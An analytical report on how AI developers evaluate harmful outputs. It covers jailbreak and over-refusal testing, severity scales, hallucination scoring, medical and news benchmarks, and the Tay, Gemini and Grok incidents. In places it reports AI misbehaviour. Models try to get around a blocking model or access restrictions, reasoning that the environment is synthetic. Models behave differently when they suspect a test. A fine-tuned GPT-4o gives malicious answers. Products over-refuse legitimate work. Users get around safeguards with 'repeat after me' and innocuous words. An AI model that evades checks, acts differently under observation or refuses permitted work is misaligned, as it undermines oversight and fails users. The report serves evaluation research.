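| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) |

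GPT-5.6 Sol scores very badly here partly because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's lead is real, but new prompts written to defeat Astra would probably narrow it. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, which guards against one way of inflating the result. The widths of the intervals are consistent with a test of about 400 prompts per subject. The intervals account for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for attack techniques not yet invented.

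Because real attackers try again after failing, a second test lets attackers adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so even a small failure rate makes it likely to fail when *n* is large. If a model fails 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing a test of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

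Real attempts aren't independent, so a formula that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success over many attempts. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but repeating a failed request gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. A developer therefore has to measure success over many attempts directly instead of calculating it from the one-attempt rate.

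OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that protect its products, so the results understate how hard it is to get harmful help from ChatGPT. Testing the model alone can still reveal faults that the safeguards hide. Shortly before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the outside tester SecureBio found that an early variant with its biological classifiers disabled rarely refused requests for help with evading screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Every variant with full production safeguards refused these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all even without the classifiers. OpenAI also found regressions in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models and, according to Mowshowitz, responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

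Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. To judge how reassuring that is, a decision-maker would also need to know how long people searched and how skilled they were.

### Over-refusal and the safety–helpfulness chart

A model that refused every request would pass all these tests, so developers also measure over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request or needlessly hedging the answer. They write harmless prompts on sensitive or easily misread subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and count how often the model refuses or lectures.

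OpenAI plots the two results together in what it calls a "Safety Pareto chart". One axis shows how often a model handles harmful requests safely, and the other shows how helpful it is on legitimate ones. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on safety and zero on helpfulness. Only making a model more cautious raises its safety score but lowers its helpfulness score, while making it better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones can raise both. OpenAI reports that all its GPT-6 models achieved a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that they gained on at least one axis and lost on neither.

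The chart helps explain a suspicious jailbreak score. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores on jailbreak tests may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model can also behave differently for different users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

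The chart is a limited guide to release because each axis is an average, so better results on fraud could hide worse results on self-harm. It also doesn't show how many nurses a model may acceptably refuse to answer in order to prevent one poisoning, which is a question of values.

In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the coding tool Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

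Users can meet many refusals even when the model itself rarely over-refuses, because separate classifiers also block requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. Evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic reduced the false alarms for Fable 5.1 but accepts that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses. Someone deciding on a release therefore needs an over-refusal rate for the finished product as well as for the model.

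### Severity

A plain failure rate gives a crude joke the same weight as a description of a suicide method, so developers report a separate rate for each subject or assign each failure a severity level.

A severity scale separates minor failures from serious ones, as in OpenAI's simulation of its coding tool Codex. The company ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, then had an automated monitor grade any misaligned action by severity. Most of these actions involved a model exceeding its instructions rather than writing something harmful, but harmful outputs can be counted the same way. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Sol at severity 1 or 2 on 14.80% of tasks and gave it 42 flags at severity 3 or above, a rate of 0.083%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 19.67% and 66 flags. Neither model received a flag at severity 4.

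Combining these results into one rate of about 15% would hide the 42 serious cases among more than 7,000 mild ones. But serious cases are so few that chance affects the comparison. If the two models were equally prone to serious failures, a gap as large as 42 against 66 would still occur about one time in fifty, so this gap is fairly good evidence of improvement. A gap of 4 against 7 would be almost no evidence, and a developer may have only that few cases of the most serious harms.

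### From hard cases to everyday use

For many harms, decision-makers want to know how often ordinary users will encounter them. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz worries less about whether a determined user can extract hateful statements than about whether such statements are rare in practice. That seems right for hateful statements, since the person who sees them is usually the one who worked to get them. It is less convincing for instructions that could be used to injure someone else, since a single success may be enough to cause harm.

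The most direct way to learn how often a model produces harmful outputs in everyday use is to sample real conversations, which a developer can do only after release. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI explains that these online measurements show how common a risk is among real users, while its tests before release are closer to a "worst case". Those tests often use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, and they are better than online measurements for finding weaknesses.

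In simulations like the one with Codex, the developer has the new model handle a sample of past requests, so the mix of tasks is realistic. But people may ask a more capable model for different things. OpenAI also cautions that its own employees' coding is a poor guide to how the public will use a model.

Models can sometimes recognise a simulation. On the Codex tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test might behave better or worse than it would in real use. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI observed that models which got around access restrictions often justified this by reasoning that the environment was synthetic. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the score alone whether such suspicion has made the model look safer or more harmful than it is in real use.

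Scores can be compared safely only between models that took the same version of a test under the same conditions. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from successive system cards because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing, and even the "same" older model may be a later version. The Astra card describes a test in which a second model blocks an action and testers check whether the first model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original test and 7.3% in a slightly updated version less than three weeks later. If a different model had scored 5% on the original test, comparing that with Sol's 7.3% would suggest a regression that the change of test alone could explain. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since OpenAI and Anthropic use different policies and prompts.

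### Public benchmarks

Public benchmarks allow that comparison across companies. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the best known, AILuminate, in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. The first version has 24,000 prompts in English. MLCommons publishes half for practice and keeps the rest secret for official tests, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. A group of grading models flags the responses that break AILuminate's policy.

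MLCommons sets most of the grades against a reference system, built from the results of open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the policy |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |

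If the reference system broke the policy on 2% of prompts, a model with a rate between 1% and 3% would be "Good". That grade means the model is about as safe as small models that anyone can download, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, the same model could drop a grade without changing. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which allows fewer than 12 bad responses on 12,000 prompts.

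A poor grade on AILuminate is a strong reason to delay a release, because the model has done worse than freely available alternatives on straightforward requests. A high grade is weaker evidence in favour of release, because the benchmark's prompts are single messages. A model could earn "Very Good" and still respond harmfully to a teenager 40 messages into a conversation about self-harm.

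## How are false outputs measured, and when do they matter for a release?

Checking a response against a written policy doesn't show whether it is true, so developers measure hallucinations separately. They need to know how often false statements reach users and which ones cause harm.

### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false outputs to both pretraining and post-training. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

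In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. It can learn spelling from the patterns in that text, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other examples. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing true statements with the task of sorting an even mixture of true and false ones by the probability the model assigns to each. They prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, provided that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are roughly accurate. A model that sorts real birthdays from fake ones no better than chance is wrong half the time, so when it has to state a birthday, it will nearly always be wrong.

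For facts like these, the error rate can be estimated from the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. Here, about 20% of the next birthdays will be missing from the training data, so the model can only guess them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version of this result that did not include prompts or the option of admitting ignorance.

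A model can also make errors because it repeats mistakes from its training text or lacks a good method. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and gets the correct count.

Hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that the way developers test models keeps post-training from pushing them further toward admitting ignorance. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fair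 answer containing hallucinations.

The theorem is solid, but it describes models before post-training. The argument about benchmarks is easier to dispute because it rests on incentives and a survey, not on an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the effect. Developers also choose their own reward signals and can use them to penalise wrong guesses. OpenAI reduced false claims between GPT-4o and GPT-5 while the old benchmarks were still standard, so models can improve without better benchmarks.

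In September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in The Conversation that people might abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. If Xing is right, a developer that trains on user approval will keep rewarding guesses even after every benchmark has stopped doing so.

A product's instructions can cause hallucinations too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a test that removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking made up answers more often than earlier models, partly because some prompts had strict requirements, such as answering with only an integer, and the model followed the format instead of pointing out that the chart was missing. A company that builds such a prompt into its own product could get more hallucinations than the model's developer found in testing.

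### A score that penalises guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. The instructions set a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

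The rule can change how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 was right 46% of the time and hallucinated 49% of the time. Ordinary marking gives it 46 points out of 100. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so it would score 46 − 3 × 49 = −101, while a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero. With a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 would score −3. This is a little unfair to GPT-5, because it wasn't told about a penalty and might have abstained more if it had been.

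A developer could also audit a model with this rule by asking it the same questions at several confidence thresholds. If the model follows the instruction and estimates its confidence accurately, fewer than 25% of the answers it gives at a threshold of 0.75 should be wrong, and fewer than 10% at 0.9. If the error rate hardly changes as the threshold rises, the model either estimates its confidence poorly or doesn't use that estimate to decide when to answer.

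The rule applies the same penalty to a wrong football score as to a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. That is a fair reason for a public leaderboard to use a simple rule, but a developer deciding on a release has a particular product in mind and can set a confidence threshold based on the harm its wrong answers would do. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). For example, *k* might be 1 for a quiz app, which gives a threshold of 50%, and 99 for drug doses, which gives 99%. A general chatbot handles both kinds of question, so no single threshold suits it.

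### Claims, responses and prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access check the responses for factual errors. It reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error, which Aigazine gives as 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Much of the gap arises because small error rates add up across the claims in a response, just as a small failure rate per message adds up over a long conversation. If a response makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 7.7%. For a research summary with thirty such claims, it is about 21%.

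Real errors don't follow this formula exactly. In OpenAI's chart for the original GPT-5, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 Thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per response and has an error rate of 4.5% per claim, or about one wrong claim for every three responses. If the errors fell at random, about 29% of responses would contain one, yet OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8%. Either the errors were clustered in a few responses or most were minor. The difference matters for a release decision because an answer that is wrong throughout can mislead a person far more than a single wrong date.

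In the December 2025 figures, the same GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. Since the earlier chart, the share of false claims had fallen by about three quarters, but the share of responses with a major error had risen by about half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the model could explain this. A release rule that capped false claims at 2% would therefore mean very little unless it also specified which test to use.

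The kind of prompt matters even more, as these results for GPT-5 models show.

| Test | Model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, December 2025 figures | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% of claims |
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, earlier chart with browsing | GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% of claims |
| Summaries of a supplied document (Vectara) | GPT-5 | 1.4% of summaries |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | GPT-5, August 2025 version | 49% of questions |

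Vectara, which runs a hallucination leaderboard, gives the model a source text, so the model only has to avoid adding to it. SimpleQA asks for facts that are hard to recall. The choice of test also affects how two models compare. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports a hallucination rate of 1.49% for GPT-4o on Vectara's test, almost the same as GPT-5's. The difference was large on ChatGPT conversations, where GPT-4o made a major error in 20.6% of responses and the standard GPT-5 model in 11.6%.

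OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which people had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It recorded whether Astra's response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at its fastest settings. As with OpenAI's other sets of hard cases, error rates on this set are far higher than in ordinary use.

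These conversations are also limited because people flag only the errors they notice. Someone will spot a wrong date for a battle they have just read about, but may accept a wrong account of how two medicines interact. The set therefore leaves out many of the falsehoods that fool people, and those should matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

Percentage improvements also need care because they don't show how many errors remain. According to OpenAI's figures in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both are real gains, but halving an error rate of 10% would still leave 5%, which is far too high for drug doses.

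极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 found more hallucinations despite its strong benchmark results. These early impressions can't establish a hallucination rate, since people post about failures more than about correct answers, but the model's developer can use them to choose which kinds of work to sample next.

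### Medicine and news

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests medical answers with 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional. Each conversation has its own marking scheme, and 262 physicians contributed to the schemes. A criterion can add up to 10 points, for example for advising the user to call an ambulance, or subtract up to 10, as for a dangerous recommendation. The score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

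A HealthBench score combines points earned for good content with points lost for errors, so it is not an accuracy rate. Suppose an answer could earn 25 points. A cautious reply that earns 12 and makes no mistakes scores 48%, and so does a fuller reply that earns 20 but loses 8 for a wrong dose. The second reply could injure somebody and the first probably couldn't, so the average score is a poor basis for blocking or allowing a release. The number of replies that lost points for something dangerous would be much more useful.

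The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card. HealthBench Professional is a newer set based on clinicians' uses. The first two columns of scores include OpenAI's correction for answer length.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench, uncorrected | Average length on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 2,904 characters |
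| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | 50.9 | 64.2 | 4,222 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 1,764 characters |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 1,760 characters |

GPT-5.1 has the worst HealthBench score of the four models, but it would have the best without the length correction, largely because it wrote more than twice as much as Astra. Astra is barely ahead of GPT-5 on the original test but 18.5 points ahead on the Professional set. OpenAI thinks frontier models are approaching the original test's noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistencies in the test hide any further progress. It trusts the Professional set more because improvements on that set better predicted improvements on other, held-back tests.

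In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, their outside test of how AI assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major problems of accuracy.

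These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, which showed that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing on had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subjects, including law, tax and current events. Some of the difference arises because the broadcasters tested earlier models. They also counted whole answers, and an answer with 22 independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has about a 20% chance of containing an error. Journalists also count a true statement with the wrong source as a fault, but it may pass a grader that checks only whether the statement is true. The journalists' stricter standard is better for a product that people use to follow the news, because readers need the source to check the claim.

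### When a falsehood should hold up a release

The error rate alone can't settle whether to release a product, because the harm from errors depends on how the product is used. A tool that suggests names for characters in a novel could be released with 1% of its claims wrong, but at the same rate, a tool that tells nurses how much of a drug to give could kill somebody in its first week.

A developer should give the most weight to errors in the uses for which it offers a model. Galactica's invented papers were so damaging because Meta had promised relevant references. The developer of a general chatbot can't avoid this standard by naming no particular use. OpenAI's system cards describe chatbots as a way for people to understand their health better, so medical errors in ChatGPT are errors in a use OpenAI offers.

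Errors matter less when users can easily check the answer. A programmer can run a piece of code, but a patient who asks whether a lump is dangerous has no such easy test. A lower error rate doesn't guarantee that fewer people will be misled, because users tend to check less as models improve. If a model is wrong in 10% of answers and its users catch nine errors in ten, 1% of answers mislead somebody. If its successor is wrong in only 2% of answers but users catch only half the errors, the result is still 1%.

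Confidence makes an error worse because it discourages checking. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is less likely to be wrong, and it shows the reader the limits of the model's information. Post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. In a chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. A confident falsehood on a subject where the model was likely to be wrong is a strong argument for delay, since the developer could have trained it to express uncertainty.

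Whether errors should block a release also depends on what people would use instead. For many ChatGPT users in August 2025, the alternative to GPT-5 was GPT-4o. The standard GPT-5 model made a major error in 11.6% of its responses, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, so blocking it over those errors would have left these users with a model that made major errors more often. The same reasoning counts against releasing a new model that gives worse medical answers than the old one, because users already have something better and lose little by waiting. The comparison is harder when the alternative is a doctor, who is usually more accurate but may be unavailable at night.

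Among false outputs, wrong medical, legal and financial answers are the strongest grounds for blocking a release, especially when the model states them confidently and its predecessor answered correctly. A high error rate on SimpleQA need not block a release, because wrong answers about topics such as an obscure prize harm few people, and most people can look up the right answer.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

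ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If users followed that advice, a developer could treat most false outputs as a nuisance.

The evidence suggests that few people check AI answers against their sources. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link in it in only 1% of visits. Many of those searches were too trivial to need checking, and some people may have checked in another way. Still, few people opened a cited source even though it took only one click.

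Professionals with a duty to check a model's output can also fail to do so. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got a false assurance that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine in June 2023. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that a tool for experts is safe because they will verify its output.

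Warnings work better when they concern a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't test a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen, but such a notice is even more impersonal and doesn't help readers tell a doubtful answer from a sound one.

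Hedges help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a model hedges on everything, users will learn to ignore the hedges as they ignore the notice. The abstention rule can reveal this problem before a release, because a model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy will score poorly at high confidence thresholds.

A warning also does not protect people who never see it, such as someone the model falsely accuses of a crime. That person can lose a job because a reader believed the accusation, and several people falsely accused in this way have sued for defamation.

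A developer who wants to rely on a disclaimer can test whether it helps people catch errors. Volunteers could work through realistic tasks using answers that contain planted errors. Half the volunteers would see the disclaimer and half wouldn't, and the developer could count how many errors each group catches. If the two groups catch about the same number, the disclaimer hasn't made the product any safer, and the developer should judge the error rate as if it weren't there.

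## When does a harmful output show a design failure rather than misuse?

A harmful output shows a design failure when it arises in ordinary or foreseeable use because of how the developer trained, configured or presented the system. Misuse can seem a weaker reason to delay a launch, since determined people can use almost any tool to do harm. LeCun's comparison of Galactica with a kitchen knife relied on this idea.

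A harmful output can be both misuse and a design failure, because misuse depends on what the user wanted and design failure on what the developer built. If a man asks an image generator to undress a photograph of a colleague and it complies at once, he has wronged her, and the developer has left out an obvious safeguard. Even though he is to blame, the product is still unsafe for anyone else whose photograph is uploaded.

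### From ordinary use to determined attack

Harmful outputs come from a range of uses, which differ in how hard the user pushes towards the harm.

| Kind of use | Example | What the developer can expect in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A patient asks whether two painkillers mix safely and gets a dangerous answer | People will ask exactly this |
| Careless use | A lawyer files a model's citations without checking them | Many people will skip the check |
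| Foreseeable misuse | A pupil asks for a sexual image of a classmate | Some people will ask, in plain words |
| Determined attack | A skilled group spends weeks on a jailbreak | Someone will try, by a method nobody can name yet |

The developer's responsibility is clearest for ordinary use and weakest for a determined attack, but the boundaries between kinds of use are unclear. Harm from careless use often also involves a design fault. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers were careless, but ChatGPT had also confirmed that an invented case was real. A jailbreak that took experts weeks to find starts as a determined attack but becomes foreseeable misuse once somebody posts it online, because anyone can then copy it.

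Most disputes concern foreseeable misuse, where the user's bad intent and the developer's missing safeguard are both plain to see.

### Harm that nobody requested

Experiments with harmless prompts give the clearest evidence of design failure because no user is trying to elicit harmful output. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Samuel Gehman and colleagues introduced the toxicity test that Galactica's developers later used, which generates 25 continuations for each sentence opening. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the harmless openings. A 2.7% risk per continuation would be enough to produce this result if the risk were independent and the same for every continuation, and the automatic classifier that scores the continuations also flags some harmless text. Still, at that rate, a service that writes millions of replies a day would produce a lot of toxic text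 for people who didn't ask for it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security holes into code without telling the user. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. On eight questions they had selected, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

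This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the bad code alone didn't cause it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the model trained on insecure code, but rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. A model can therefore resist misuse fairly well and still harm people who ask it something innocent, and a developer who ran only jailbreak tests would miss the problem. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior elsewhere by accident, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, even though no company would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code.

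Google's Gemini is an example from a released product. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to the Gemini app that could create images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, blamed two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people, since a user anywhere in the world might ask for a picture of football players, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

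Gemini's tuning caused the problem, so this was a design failure. Some users were surely trying to embarrass Google, but a teacher preparing a lesson on Vikings could have got the same pictures. The harm was fairly mild, though, because most of the images were absurd or insulting rather than dangerous, and Google could deal with them by pausing one feature.

### Hostile users and a faulty design

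Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, in March 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had drawn it into offensive conversations and it was posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft then shut it down. Many of the pranksters came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to Fortune (2016).

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, called this a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Lee didn't say how the attack worked. PCWorld reports a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated what they said next and added it to its vocabulary.

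Lee pointed out that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had never faced such abuse. Motherboard found it hard to understand how Microsoft had missed that Twitter was often a hub for abusive language. This criticism seems right. XiaoIce had shown that the design could work among friendly users, but Microsoft was now letting anonymous strangers teach a bot that published its replies to everyone. Anyone could have seen that risk without knowing about "repeat after me", so the design was at fault as well as the users who misused the bot.

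Nine years later, Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar failure with its chatbot Grok on the same platform, by then called X. People can bring Grok into public conversations through the account @grok. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI traced the posts to an update released at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update accidentally restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours.

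To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It identified three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes from the company's statement. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". Together, they led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

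On this account, hostile users still played a part, since Grok picked up much of its tone from them. Musk emphasised their part when he posted that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But some users of a large social network are certain to post hateful things under public threads, and xAI had instructed the model to match their tone.

The three lines may not have been the whole cause. NDTV reported that xAI said the faulty code was unrelated to Grok's core language model. On July 12, however, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He had also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. According to PBS, the replies included claims that second-hand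 smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points to another instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend. It told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". These explanations can all be partly true, since an instruction may bring out a tendency that the training data created. xAI controlled all of these causes, but they call for different fixes. It could delete an instruction in minutes, while bad training data might require a new model.

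### Grok's sexualised images of real people

Grok's next major failure involved images that users had asked for. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), findings published that June, describes how the feature developed. From March 2025, users could have @grok generate images, and from about April they could have it edit existing ones. In July, xAI introduced a model that was better at preserving a real person's face. On December 23–24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's own website to edit the picture.

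In the following days, people asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions. Three groups of researchers estimated the scale. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a *New York Times* analysis that used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined images from posts that mentioned Grok, and Computer Weekly reported its results.

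| Researchers | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% probably showed women in a sexualised way, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images that Grok posted from December 31 to January 8 |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

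The totals differ partly because they use different definitions. CCDH included men and children, and its definition of sexualised images covered people in underwear or swimwear. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so sampling error hardly affects its estimate of 3 million. Its estimate for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

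According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also said that it hadn't looked at the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore have shown consenting adults or invented people. But if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days. The *Times* and CCDH counts also leave out images that people made privately on Grok's app and website, which xAI told the Canadian regulator it had no reliable way to break down.

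xAI and its sister company X told the regulator that "adversarial users" had got around their safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". They began investigating on December 28, when @grok posted an apology for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. On January 8, X limited image creation through @grok to paying users, and about a week later it said that @grok would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. By January 13–14, close to 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, so the problem did respond to restrictions or to the public outcry. Conger and colleagues found gaps, however. Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

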